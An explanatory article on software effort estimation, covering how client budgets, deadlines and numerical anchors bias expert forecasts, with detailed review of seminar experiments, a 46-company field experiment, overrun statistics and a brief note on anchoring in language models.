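# How effort estimates turn into targets: client budgets, management pressure and expert forecasts

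## Estimates, targets and commitments

Effort estimation means forecasting how much work a task or project will take, usually in work-hours or man-months (a man-month is the work one person does in a month). Companies use these forecasts to choose projects, assign staff, set schedules and quote prices. Much of the research concerns software, where the forecast tends to come from an experienced person's judgement. That person often knows beforehand what the client hopes to pay or when a manager wants the work finished. Researchers have studied how this knowledge affects the forecast and how the forecast then becomes a promise. Their results depend on distinguishing between several things that people commonly call an "estimate".

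### Effort as a distribution

Before a project starts, nobody knows exactly how much effort it will take. The team might misread a requirement, for example, and have to build something twice. It is therefore better to think of future effort as a distribution, a range of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Magne Jørgensen's *Communication of software cost estimates* gives an example in which the most optimistic outcome, which has a very low probability, is 70–90 man-months and the most likely is 90–110. There is an even chance that the project will need no more than 110–130 man-months, and an 85% chance that it will need no more than 130–150. The most pessimistic outcomes lie above 190.

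In this example, the most optimistic outcome is about 20 man-months below the most likely one, while the most pessimistic is 80 or more above it. Statisticians call this lopsided shape skewed, with a long upper tail. The basic reason is that work takes some minimum effort even when everything goes right, but there is no maximum. For IT systems, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) suggest a more specific mechanism in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*: the components depend on one another, so a problem in one can set off problems in others. Their computer simulation shows that such chain reactions could produce a long tail, but not that they caused the overruns in real projects. The skew is easy to find in real data. When Jørgensen plotted the actual effort of 42 Norwegian software projects as a percentage of their estimated most likely effort, he found a long tail of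 overruns.

Four kinds of estimate correspond to different places on this distribution:

| Kind of estimate | What it means | Chance that the work takes more | In the example (man-months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | The effort needed if almost nothing goes wrong | Above 80% | 70–90 |
| Most likely | The single most probable effort (the mode) | 61–80% | 90–110 |
| Median, or P50 | The effort with an even chance of being too low | About 50% | 110–130 |
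| Risk-averse | An effort that the work is unlikely to exceed | 40% or less (15% for a P85) | 130–150 for the P85 |

A PX estimate is the figure with an X% chance of being enough. Jørgensen used the percentage bands for ideal, most likely and risk-averse estimates to sort companies' estimates, but other cut-offs would have been reasonable.

When the distribution of possible effort has a long upper tail, the work will probably take more than the "most likely" effort. That estimate is the mode, the peak of the curve, and more than half of the total probability is spread thinly over the many values above it. If the distribution were symmetric, the most likely estimate and the median would be the same.

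Even a budget set at the median is too low on average. Suppose a project has five equally likely outcomes: 90, 100, 120, 150 and 240 man-months. The median is 120, but the mean is 140. A company that budgets 120 for each of many such projects will use about 17% more effort than planned, even though its estimator made no mistake. Jørgensen concludes that planning real projects on either the most likely effort or the median also leads to overruns on average. So an average overrun doesn't by itself show that anyone was biased or under pressure.

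In *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, Jørgensen still considers a single-number estimate fine as long as the estimator says where on the distribution it lies. Software professionals often leave that out, and they mean different things by their estimates.

### What someone wants and what someone promises

A target is the effort, cost or date that someone wants. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, Steve McConnell gives the example of a company that needs version 2.1 ready to demonstrate at a trade show in May. The date comes from the trade show's calendar. It might be a good business objective, but it doesn't indicate how much work version 2.1 involves.

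Two further terms come from Jørgensen, by way of Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Buying time in software development*. Planned effort is the effort that goes into the project plan. Effort-to-win is the figure that the client or the market would accept in a bid. Jørgensen wants people to keep both apart from the PX estimate, because planning, bidding and forecasting have different purposes. Finally, a commitment is a promise to deliver stated work by a date or for a price. Each term answers its own question:

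- Effort estimate: how much work will this take, and how probable is it that the figure will be enough?
- Target: how much would we like it to take?
- Planned effort: how much do we set aside for it?
- Effort-to-win: how much would the client accept?
- Commitment: what have we promised?

One project can have several different effort figures without contradiction, because each serves a different purpose. Suppose a firm's median estimate is 120 man-months, its sales director wants the job done in 90, the client would probably accept a price based on 100, and the project manager sets aside 130. The firm might sign at 100, knowing that it will probably lose money on the job, because it hopes for later business from the same client. That could be a bad decision, but it would be an informed one. The problem arises when people inside the firm come to believe that the work will take 100 man-months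 because that is what the contract allows. According to Matsubara and colleagues, an estimate may become a target or a commitment, but neither of those should become an estimate.

People often confuse estimates, targets and commitments. McConnell observes that executives who ask for an "estimate" often want a commitment, or a plan for meeting a target. One tip in O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Software Estimation Tips* is therefore to ask whether a single-number "estimate" is really a target.

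Padding is effort added to an estimate beyond what the estimator believes the task needs. An overrun is the amount by which actual effort exceeds the estimate, so its size depends on which of the four kinds of estimate someone wrote down at the start.

### Anchoring

A target can influence an estimate by acting as an anchor, which is a number that someone sees before making a judgement and that pulls the judgement towards itself. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974. They had each person watch a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

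An anchor can also come from a person's own first steps in a calculation. In another of their experiments, people had five seconds to multiply the numbers from one to eight. The median answer was 512 when the sequence began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320.

Psychologists still disagree about why this happens. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. A software estimator might start at the client's 50 hours and work upwards to 80 when the job needs 150. Another explanation is that considering the anchor brings to mind information that fits it. An estimator with 50 hours in mind would then read the specification and think mostly of the simple way to build each feature. Either could happen without the estimator noticing.

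A few later studies that used plainly random anchors, such as a die roll, failed to find the effect. This offers little reassurance about client budgets, which are never plainly random. Their influence is also hard to study because a budget can contain useful information. A client who expects to pay for 50 hours may have a small system in mind, in which case it is sensible to move the estimate towards the client's figure. An experiment has to separate this reasonable use of information from influence that the estimator would not endorse.

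In *What We Do and Don’t Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen (2014) thinks that knowing the budget, the client's expectations or the time available strongly misleads estimators, perhaps more than anything else does.

### Why judgement dominates

Anchoring would not affect a purely mechanical forecast, but few software companies make one. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* collects surveys and company studies from the 1990s and early 2000s. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 83% of estimators mainly used informal comparison with earlier work, and 7% used models. Among Dutch organisations that made estimates, 62% based them on intuition and experience and 16% on formal models. At one large telecom company, 84% of project estimates came from expert judgement. Jørgensen found no study in which most estimates came from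 formal models.

There are decent reasons for this preference. The same review covers fifteen comparisons of experts with models. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. The experts did better in every experiment where the model had not been calibrated to the organisation's own projects. Models also take more effort to apply, and people may distrust a calculation they don't understand.

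Industry still appears to prefer expert judgement because it is intuitive, according to an analysis of 14 reviews cited in *Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2022), a survey of earlier reviews. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) cites another review on industry's limited use of neural-network models.

Formal models would give only partial protection, because they often need an expert to supply inputs such as the team's productivity. Expert judgement, as Jørgensen defines it, includes a significant step that the expert can't fully explain or reconstruct. If a budget has affected that step, reviewing the reasoning may not reveal the effect.

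### How large overruns are

The usual figure for software projects is an average overrun of about 30%. Jørgensen gave this figure in 2014 and added that accuracy had hardly changed since the 1980s. Older surveys roughly fit it. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen examined ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002 and concluded that 60–80% of projects ran over budget or schedule, with a likely average overrun of 30–40% in effort and cost. These numbers are rough because none of the ten surveys had a procedure to ensure a random sample, and at least one had a response rate of only 22.5%.

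The Standish Group's 1994 Chaos Report, the best known of the ten surveys, put the average cost overrun at 89%. The survey deserves little weight because Standish refused to explain how it had chosen its respondents, and respondents apparently had to record a project that finished ahead of plan as one with "less than 20% overrun".

Newer datasets are far larger, but they measure cost instead of effort. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) covers 5,360 IT projects, whose actual cost averaged 1.73 times the estimate at the final investment decision. About 18% cost over 50% more than estimated. The 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, whose sample probably overlaps with this one, covers projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Its average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, but the median was 1.0, and overruns were about as common as underruns.

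The typical project in the 2022 data came in close to budget, and a minority with very large overruns produced the high average. The most extreme was a small workflow job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. That one job, out of 4,677, adds about six percentage points to the average overrun.

This makes it risky to compare averages over time. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reports an average cost overrun of 27% in 1,471 projects, with one project in six overrunning by 200% on average. (If these are simple averages, the other five-sixths must have finished slightly under budget on average.) The rise from 27% to 73% probably reflects how many disasters each sample happened to contain more than any decline in estimating. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) concludes that the tail for IT projects is so fat that the distribution has no finite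 mean. If that is right, the average overrun won't settle on a stable value even in larger samples.

For effort on ordinary software projects, 30% is an old figure but still a reasonable one to work with. The baseline behind such figures also needs care. In the 2022 data, people typically presented their cost estimates as "most likely" cases, but the budgets were negotiated within the organisation, so what the researchers recorded as estimates may already have been partly targets.

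### Four routes to a commitment that is too low

A finished project's accounts show what it cost and what the supplier had promised, but not why the promise was too low. There are at least four possible reasons, which the earlier project with a median estimate of 120 man-months can illustrate.

A client's hopes can influence an estimate without the estimator noticing. For example, an estimator who would otherwise have forecast 120 hears that the client hopes for 80 and forecasts 100 instead. The forecast is honest in the sense that the estimator believes it.

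An estimator can also deliberately write down 90 while still believing 120, usually under pressure. According to *The best defense is a good defense* (2022), managers and clients sometimes press estimators whose figures conflict with a target until the figures are acceptable to the people receiving them. The estimator still has the better forecast in mind but doesn't report it.

An estimate can become a commitment through a misunderstanding, even if nobody is biased or gives way to pressure. Suppose the estimator says 80, meaning the effort needed if almost nothing goes wrong. The manager thinks the team is unlikely to exceed 80 and promises that figure to the client.

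Choosing the lowest bid tends to produce a commitment that is too low, even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose ten firms bid for a project, some estimating too high and some too low, and the client accepts the lowest bid. The winner will probably be a firm that estimated too low, and its estimate becomes the commitment. Economists call this the winner's curse. It can happen even if the client's wishes don't influence any estimator's judgement, because the client chooses among the estimates after they are finished.

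## Seminar experiments in which a customer names a number

Researchers can measure how a client's expectations affect effort estimates by giving several groups the same specification, telling each group something different about those expectations, and comparing the estimates. Many of these experiments took place at seminars, where software professionals estimated the effort for systems that nobody was going to build.

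### 1,000 hours or 50 hours

*The Impact of Customer Expectation on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Sjøberg, 2004) reports an early experiment of this kind. Software professionals at an estimation seminar read a specification and estimated how many work-hours the system would take. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 work-hours was a reasonable estimate, and another read that the customer thought 50 was. A control group read nothing about the customer's view.

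Participants in the two groups that saw a number also read a warning that the customer "knows very little" about how much work his specification implies, and that they should not let his expectations affect their estimate (Jørgensen, 2008, *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*). Their task was to give a realistic estimate for a system that met the requirements and had sufficient quality.

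The control group's estimates averaged 456 work-hours, compared with 555 in the group that saw 1,000 and 99 in the group that saw 50.

The low number had a far larger effect than the high one, possibly because 1,000 is only about twice the control group's average of 456 hours, while 50 is about a ninth of it. Jørgensen's slides don't give group sizes or the spread of individual answers, so a few people with very high estimates could account for the gap between the control group's 456 and the high group's 555. A few unusual answers are less likely to explain the low group's result. Nobody can estimate less than zero hours, so if the average was 99, at most 22% of that group can have estimated 456 hours or more.

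Afterwards, none of the participants felt that the customer's figure had affected them much, and most said that it hadn't affected them at all. They had no way to check this, because each of them made only one estimate and couldn't know what they would have written without the figure.

### Two months or twenty months

For his master's thesis at the University of Toronto, *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, Aranda (2005) gave people more material and more time. He and his supervisor, Steve Easterbrook, also published the experiment as a paper. Participants received a ten-page requirements document for a system to process and report foreign trade statistics, and three pages about the client and the development team. They worked alone, used any method or software they liked, and typically took about an hour and a half. Of the 23 participants, 18 were computer science graduate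 students and five worked in the software industry. Thirteen had estimated real software projects before.

The number appeared in a quotation from a manager at the client organisation. The manager admitted having no experience with software projects, guessed that this one would take about 2 months (about 20 in another group's version), and promised to wait for the participants' better estimate. In the control group's version, the manager made no guess. Aranda asked for the project's duration in months, whereas Jørgensen and Sjøberg had asked for work-hours.

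| Manager's guess | Participants | Median estimate (months) | Mean estimate (months) | Mean among experienced estimators | Mean among those relying on expert judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 9 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| None | 6 | 7 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 20 months | 8 | 16 | 17.4 | 17.8 | 15.4 |

The 20-month group's average was about two and a half times the 2-month group's (p < 0.001) and was also higher than the control group's (p < 0.01). But the 2-month group's average was only 1.5 months below the control group's, and that difference was not statistically significant.

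The experiment therefore provides little evidence about clients who name too low a number. With groups of nine and six people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the low number runs from a cut of about six months to an increase of about three months. Aranda suggests that more participants might have revealed a difference, that 2 months may have been the wrong number, or that people who hear no number are already optimistic.

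Experience did not visibly reduce the anchor's effect. Among the 13 people who had estimated real projects, the averages followed the same pattern, and the 20-month group was again significantly higher than the other two. Thirteen people in three groups are too few to show whether experience weakens the effect a little. In a study of property pricing that Aranda describes, an anchor influenced both real estate professionals and amateurs, but the professionals less. Only seven people in the experiment mainly used a formal model, too few to show whether such models help.

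Participants also stated how far off their estimates might be, on average 26% either way. A person who knows that a forecast is uncertain could compensate for a misleading number by giving a very wide range, but the two groups' average ranges were too narrow to overlap. For the same project, the longest duration that people in the 2-month group considered possible was 8.7 months on average, while the shortest that people in the 20-month group considered possible was 12.8 months.

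*Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation* (Çalıklı and Alhamed, 2025) describes the anchoring index, which can be used to compare experiments with different units. The index is the difference between two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the numbers they saw. It is zero if everyone ignores the number and 100% if everyone repeats it. It is 48% for the customer who named 1,000 or 50 hours and 59% for Aranda's manager, compared with 36% for the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The index leaves out the control group, so it doesn't show whether the low or the high number had more effect.

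### A number inside a question

In both of these experiments, someone on the client's side had an opinion about how long the work would take, but a number can have a similar effect even when nobody offers it as an opinion. Erik Løhre, a social psychologist at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, studied this in experiments with 381 professional software developers. Løhre and Jørgensen (2016), *Numerical anchors and their strong effects on software development effort estimates*, reports the experiments, and Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes two of them.

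In one experiment, developers estimated how long a searchable library system on the web would take to build. Those first asked whether it would take less than ten hours estimated about 30 hours, while those who weren't asked estimated about 60. Løhre thinks the second group was probably closer to the truth.

The other job was to build a web application for showing information on maps. Developers in one group first said how likely the job was to take less than 1,000 hours, which is about six months of work for one person. Nearly all thought that 1,000 hours would be enough. Their own estimates then averaged 160 hours, compared with 40 in the control group.

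So these developers had considered 1,000 hours, judged that the job would take less, and still gave estimates four times as high as the control group's. The high number also had a much larger effect here than in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's seminar, possibly because 1,000 hours is 25 times what the control group thought the map application would need.

People often ask questions like these without meaning to influence anybody. Løhre agrees, for example, that a homeowner who wants a bathroom renovated shouldn't ask the plumber whether it will take a week. Asking how long it will take carries less risk of an overrun.

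### How much can you finish in a week?

Another common way to ask about effort is to name a period and ask how much work fits into it. A manager might do this when planning the next week, or a client when the budget is fixed. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik (2010), in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, compared this question with the usual one, which asks how much effort a given piece of work needs.

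In one experiment, 54 employees of a web-development company received a description of a system for booking dinners at work, written as eight user stories (short descriptions of what a user should be able to do). About half of the employees estimated the work-hours for the whole system. The others first estimated how many stories the company could deliver in the first week, with about 30 work-hours available, and then how many hours the remaining stories would take. Adding the 30 hours to the second answer gives a total for the whole system. The median total was 220 hours in the group that estimated the whole system directly and 85 hours in the group that started with the first week (p < 0.001).

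People who got the reversed question allowed about 10 hours per story in the first week and 13 after that, while people who got the ordinary question allowed about 28. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik suggest that the reversed question lowers estimates because someone who has to say how much fits into a week starts from the whole system and cuts it down, but not far enough. For example, someone who settles on three stories in 30 hours has allowed ten hours each, and would then apply a similar rate to the other five.

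A second experiment, with different professionals, gave medians of 200 hours for the ordinary question and 120 for the reversed one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19, even in a one-tailed test). Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik argue that a result in the same direction still supports the first experiment. It does, but only weakly. The ordinary question's median was 2.6 times the reversed question's in the first experiment and 1.7 times in the second.

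The length of the period also affects the estimates, at least for students. One group estimated how many pages an imagined friend could copy by hand in half an hour, and another estimated how many she could copy in two hours. Both groups then estimated the time she would need for the rest of a 24-page chapter. The median total was 270 minutes in the half-hour group and 420 minutes in the two-hour group. The typical answer was four pages in half an hour but only eight in two hours, so the half-hour group imagined a friend who wrote twice as fast.

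Çalıklı and Alhamed gave the dinner-booking task to three language models. Over 30 runs with each question, the reversed version lowered the median estimate from 2,000 hours to 120 for GPT-4, from 1,200 to 150 for Llama 3.1, and from 160 to 80 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They found the same downward shift with specifications they assembled from open-source projects.

GPT-4's answers also illustrate why a lower estimate isn't always worse. When 46 software companies were paid to estimate almost the same system, their median was 190 hours, much closer to 120 than to 2,000.

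### Is the customer's number evidence?

Not all of this is necessarily bias. A specification usually leaves room for simple and elaborate versions of a system, and a customer's number, like a budget, may indicate how simple a version they want. Moving the estimate towards that number would then be sensible.

It is possible to work out how much trust this would require. Suppose that an estimator takes a weighted average of the customer's figure and their own:

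estimate = w × customer's figure + (1 − w) × own figure

An estimator whose own figure would have been 456 hours must give the customer's figure a weight of 0.88 to arrive at 99 after seeing 50. That means trusting the customer about seven times as much as oneself, just after reading that the customer knows very little. Arriving at 555 after seeing 1,000 requires a weight of only 0.18, although both groups read the same description of the customer. The weights could differ because a low figure reveals more about the system the customer wants than a high one does, but 0.88 still seems far too high.

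Absurd numbers provide a better test, because a sensible estimator should trust them less. In another experiment, software professionals estimated a task after learning that the customer expected it to take 800, 40 or 4 hours. They too were told to disregard the customer's figure. The median estimate was 160 hours in the control group, 300 in the 800-hour group, 100 in the 40-hour group and 60 in the 4-hour group. By the same formula, the weight on the customer's figure was 0.50 for 40 hours and 0.64 for 4 hours, so the professionals moved further towards the less believable number in both relative and absolute terms.

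Some numbers carry no information about the job, such as the 30 hours in the reversed question, which were only the time available in the first week. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, randomly divided 56 professionals from one company into two groups. One group first estimated a small task and the other a large one, and then both estimated the same medium-sized task. The median estimate for that task was 95 hours after the small task and 195 hours after the large one. The layout of a specification can also affect estimates. Jørgensen gave students the same text either on one page or spread over seven, and their estimates averaged 117 hours for the one-page version and 173 hours for the seven-page version.

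The objection can't explain the whole effect, because a number from an unrelated task was enough to halve an estimate. Some of the drop from 456 hours to 99 may still have come from sensible guesses about what the customer wanted, and nobody recorded what sort of system the participants had in mind.

### What the instruction to ignore the number settles

In an ordinary project, an estimator may be right to take some account of the client's budget, but Jørgensen and Sjøberg clearly told their participants not to. So even if the customer's 50 hours was good evidence, the group that saw it didn't produce the estimate the researchers had asked for.

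We can't tell from the instruction whether participants noticed what they were doing. Some may have reasoned that a customer who expects 50 hours will never pay for 456, and written down a number the customer might accept. Aranda tried to reduce this pressure by having participants read the manager's remark instead of hearing it, and by having the manager call the number a guess. He concludes that the effect probably came from judgement and not social pressure, which seems right for his experiment.

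The participants' denials are further evidence, though weak, that they didn't notice the number's effect. Estimators can't rule out that a customer's number affected a step they can't explain, which Jørgensen's *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* places between understanding the problem and naming a figure. Someone who knowingly went along with the customer might also have been reluctant to admit it.

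It is also unclear whether the instruction helped. Both groups that saw a number also saw the instruction, so the number's effect without it is unknown. The instruction may even have made matters worse. *First Impressions in Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen and Løhre, 2012) reports four studies in which developers answered questions about two misleading numbers. A client might first ask whether a job would take less than 10 hours, when 100 to 300 was more likely, and later ask whether it would take less than 800. The first number had a strong effect and the second a noticeable one. Telling developers to forget the first number seemed to strengthen its effect, perhaps because they had to think about it again. Teaching people about such biases seems to work better than an instruction, although in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software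 Developers* (2018) it reduced the effect without removing it.

### Quick estimates of work that nobody did

Seminar participants have little time, which may lead them to rely on superficial cues. They don't fully follow their usual procedures, and some lack experience with the kind of system they are estimating. They also work alone, whereas a company might have several people discuss an estimate before sending it. Jørgensen lists all of these as reasons for caution. Participants also risk nothing by estimating badly, since nobody will hold them to their figures.

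Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because Aranda's participants could take as long as they liked. Quick estimates can also be reasonable when nobody has named a number. The web-company employees who answered the ordinary question about the dinner-booking system spent no more than ten minutes on it, and their median of 220 hours was close to the 190 hours of the 46 companies. A careful estimator, or a group, might still resist the customer's figure better than someone in a hurry.

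The experiments also measure only how far a number moves an estimate, and can't show how wrong the estimate becomes, because nobody built the systems. The averages of 99 and 555 hours can't both be good forecasts for the same specification, but the experiment doesn't show which is worse. The control group's 456 hours may have been too low as well. If the system had needed the usual 30% more than that, it would have taken 593 hours, and the group that saw the misleading figure of 1,000 would have come closest.

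Jørgensen considers experiments in artificial settings useful for proving that an effect exists, and thinks field experiments can be the best way to measure its size. When he gave companies a low budget in paid estimation work, their estimates also fell, but by less than in the seminars.

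## Forty-six companies given a low budget or a short deadline

In a field experiment published in 2011, Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad, both of the Simula Research Laboratory, hired 46 software companies to estimate the effort for the same five projects. Some companies received a project's original specification, while others received a version with a misleading detail, such as a very low budget or a very short deadline.

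### An ordinary paid job

Jørgensen described the experiment in a presentation in Copenhagen in May 2008. The companies did outsourced development in twelve countries. Fifteen were in Russia, seven in India, and five each in Ukraine and Pakistan. The other 14 were in Vietnam and seven other Eastern European countries. The researchers accepted only estimators who had worked professionally on similar projects.

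Each company received between $400 and $4,000 for its estimates, with an average of about $1,500, so the researchers must have spent roughly $69,000 in all. The companies expected the estimation to take 40 to 200 work-hours, or 8 to 40 hours per project.

The companies thought this was a normal assignment, not an experiment. The researchers told them to provide realistic estimates and said they would not be invited to develop the systems.

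Each company received a randomly chosen version of each specification. Group sizes differed between projects (24 and 22 companies for one, 23 and 23 for another), so the same company could apparently get a misleading version of one specification and the original of another. Software companies' estimates vary widely, as the results confirmed, so without random allocation the companies that saw the low budget might simply have been the more optimistic ones.

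### Four misleading details

The low budget, a preliminary $10,000 from the client, appeared early in the specification of the largest project. Jørgensen equates it with about 100 work-hours. Companies also read that the budget "is not built on any knowledge about the actual cost" and that the client would extend it if a good system needed more. The researchers told the companies not to use the budget as input to their estimates.

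The short deadline was for a smaller project. The client expected development to start on 3 February 2008 and the system to launch on 23 February. According to the text, "This three week period should include all development and testing."

For a third project, the researchers changed only the layout, fitting the same words onto three pages instead of twelve. The remaining misleading detail was how little effort had gone into the system that the new one would replace.

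| Change to the specification | Median with the change (work-hours) | Median with the original (work-hours) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 preliminary budget | 724 (23 companies) | 956 (23 companies) | 24% lower |
| Three-week deadline | 142 (24 companies) | 214 (21 companies) | 34% lower |
| Three pages instead of twelve | 295 (24 companies) | 330 (22 companies) | 11% lower |

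The Copenhagen slides contain no medians for the old-system detail, but Jørgensen and Grimstad report in their article that it lowered the median too. (One slide has a heading about the old system above the text about the budget. The medians of 724 and 956 clearly belong to the budget, because Jørgensen (2008), in *How to avoid impact from irrelevant and misleading information*, a talk in Munich two days earlier, presented them together with the budget text.)

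### Which of the effects were significant?

The researchers described these results differently. In a 2008 talk in Oslo, *Estimering av systemutviklingsarbeid*, Grimstad said that preliminary results pointed to a large effect in realistic settings too. A week later in Copenhagen, Jørgensen called the effect of the budget large and significant, and that of the deadline very large and significant. But according to Jørgensen and Grimstad's 2011 article, only the deadline led to a large, statistically significant drop, and the other three effects were much weaker than in the laboratory. In a review of the article, Aranda noted that most of the effects appeared to be present but were often too weak to reach significance.

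Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because an effect can be large for a company that has to work with the estimate and still be much smaller than in a seminar. Jørgensen said both things about the budget on the same slide. The slides and the article do conflict on whether the budget effect was statistically significant. Here the article should carry more weight, because it is the later and fuller analysis and the slides give no p-values.

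The slides give the quartiles of all the companies' estimates, which are enough to calculate rough 95% confidence intervals. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the interval for the effect of the budget runs from a cut of about 44% to an increase of about 3%. The interval for the deadline runs from a cut of about 56% to almost no change, and the one for the page layout from a cut of 38% to an increase of 29%.

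By this calculation, the budget and deadline results are both close to the usual threshold for significance, while the layout result is far from it. A different test could easily move the budget or deadline result across the threshold, which may be why the budget effect was significant in 2008 and not in 2011.

The claim that a short deadline lowered estimates therefore holds, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. The data don't support the claim that the budget had a significant effect, but that isn't evidence that it had no effect, and a cut of 24% is still the best single guess. All four medians fell, which gives some support to the idea that at least one of the four details mattered. If none had, all four would have fallen only about one time in sixteen.

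Matsubara and colleagues cite a paper by Jørgensen and Grimstad for the unqualified claim that knowing an unrealistic client budget led to lower estimates. The field experiment can't support that claim by itself, but it is still reasonable to believe it about paid work because the seminar experiments had already shown an effect in the same direction.

These results don't show that deadlines influence companies more than budgets do. The two cuts, 34% and 24%, differ by much less than the uncertainty in either of them. They also come from different projects, and there is no common scale for comparing how extreme three weeks and $10,000 are.

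### How much smaller than in the seminars?

The budget's effect is the easiest to compare with the seminar result, because the 100-hour budget was about as far below the ordinary estimates as the customer's 50 hours was in the seminar. The budget lowered the median estimate by 24%, whereas the customer's number lowered the average estimate by 78%, which is far outside the rough confidence interval for the budget's effect.

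The earlier weighting formula gives the same picture. In the seminar, the weight on the customer's figure was 0.88. For the companies, it is

(956 − 724) / (956 − 100) = 0.27

That is less than a third of the seminar weight, but still more than one would expect for a budget that was set without knowledge of the cost and that the companies were supposed to ignore.

The comparison for page layout is weaker. Students' estimates were 32% lower for the short version of a specification, and the companies' were 11% lower. But the long version was seven times the length of the short one in pages for the students, and only four times for the companies. The companies also varied so much that we can't rule out a true effect of 32%. In the Munich talk, Jørgensen said that the layout effect was fortunately not very large in the field, and that more time and greater expertise seem to reduce it.

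Time and expertise are plausible reasons for the difference in the budget effect as well. Someone with a day or more can list the parts of a system and estimate each one, so the total depends less on a first impression. But the experiment didn't vary time or expertise, so it can't show whether either one helped. Other things also differed between the seminar and the field. The seminar customer thought that 50 hours was a reasonable estimate, while the client in the field experiment offered to pay more if necessary. That offer alone could have made the number easier to dismiss.

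The companies may also have thought the budget covered more than 100 hours of work. Equating $10,000 with 100 hours assumes a price of $100 an hour. Jørgensen describes this as typical pricing in the country where the system would be built, but these companies evidently worked for much less. An average of $1,500 for 40 to 200 hours of estimation is $7.50 to $37.50 an hour. A company that charged $25 an hour for development could have read $10,000 as 400 hours. The weight on the client's figure would then be 0.42, and the budget would have been a much milder test than the customer's 50 hours. If the companies made this conversion, some of the gap between laboratory and field comes from the size of the budget and not from the setting.

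Nothing like this affects the deadline, since three weeks is the same length of time in every country. The gap nearly disappears for the deadline, whose effect was almost as large as in similar laboratory studies, according to Jørgensen and Grimstad.

*Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, a conference abstract by Jørgensen and Grimstad about the same companies, explains this pattern by distinguishing totally irrelevant information from information that matters to the project but misleads the forecast. The number of pages is totally irrelevant, and a careful estimator learns to ignore it, but developers need to know the deadline and so can't ignore it. This explanation seems sensible, but it doesn't fit the budget result very well. A client's budget also matters to a project, yet the final article groups its effect with the much weaker ones. The distinction therefore depends mostly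 on the deadline result.

More recent research on anchoring in other areas has also found smaller effects. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) combined 53 studies of how numbers influence what people will pay or accept for something, and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than the early studies had reported. *Anchoring in Payment* covers 16 field studies, with 21,997 observations, in which customers chose what to pay. Anchors influenced real payments, but several refinements that ought to strengthen anchoring, such as using a more precise number, made no difference when people were spending their own money. In hypothetical versions of the same choices, anchoring was as large and reliable as earlier research suggested. These studies are only loosely relevant to software companies because they concern payments rather than forecasts of work, but they make it less surprising that a seminar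 exaggerates the effect of anchoring.

In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) describe the anchoring effects in the field experiment as "a bit weaker" than is typical in the laboratory. That understates how weak the budget's effect was, at least if the companies read the budget as 100 hours. But even a weak effect can cause large overruns. If 956 hours was the right forecast, a company that promised 724 would overrun by 32%, about the average for software projects. If 214 hours was right, a company that promised 142 would overrun by 51%.

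### Why three weeks shouldn't mean less work

A client who wants a system in three weeks still wants the same system. To finish sooner, a company normally puts more people on the job, who then spend time dividing the work, keeping one another informed and fitting the pieces together. A short deadline should therefore increase the number of work-hours, if it has any effect.

A Lego experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe gives an idea of how much total working time can rise with team size. Teams of two or four people built the same model, and the researchers added up the time of everyone in the team. Pairs used 36 minutes in total, while teams of four used 53. The builders had expected a smaller increase, from 23 minutes to 30. Students at another university, who only watched, tended to expect the larger teams to use less time in total.

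The companies' median estimate fell by a third under the deadline. Forgetting about coordination doesn't explain this drop, because the deadline would then have left their estimates unchanged.

The correct increase was probably small for this project. The period from 3 to 23 February 2008 contains 15 working days, or 120 hours for one full-time developer. Two developers could have done 214 hours of work in that time, and two people don't need much coordination. The median of 142 hours is not far above what a single developer could do, so perhaps some estimators started by imagining one person busy for three weeks. This would resemble the effect of the reversed question that Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik studied.

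Jørgensen suggested in Copenhagen that the deadline might lead to wishful thinking. Simula's *Human judgment in planning and estimation of software projects*, another set of slides on the experiment, adds that the deadline may make estimators believe the system is small.

Good evidence from outside software supports this second explanation. Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, had 116 people solve the same jigsaw puzzle on a computer. Some had a limit of 5 minutes, some had 15 and some had no limit. The limits made little difference to the solvers, who took 2.2 minutes on average with the short limit, 2.8 with the long one and 2.2 with none. Other people, offered a bonus for accuracy, then predicted the average time under one of the limits. They predicted 3.5 minutes for the short limit and 6.9 for the long one.

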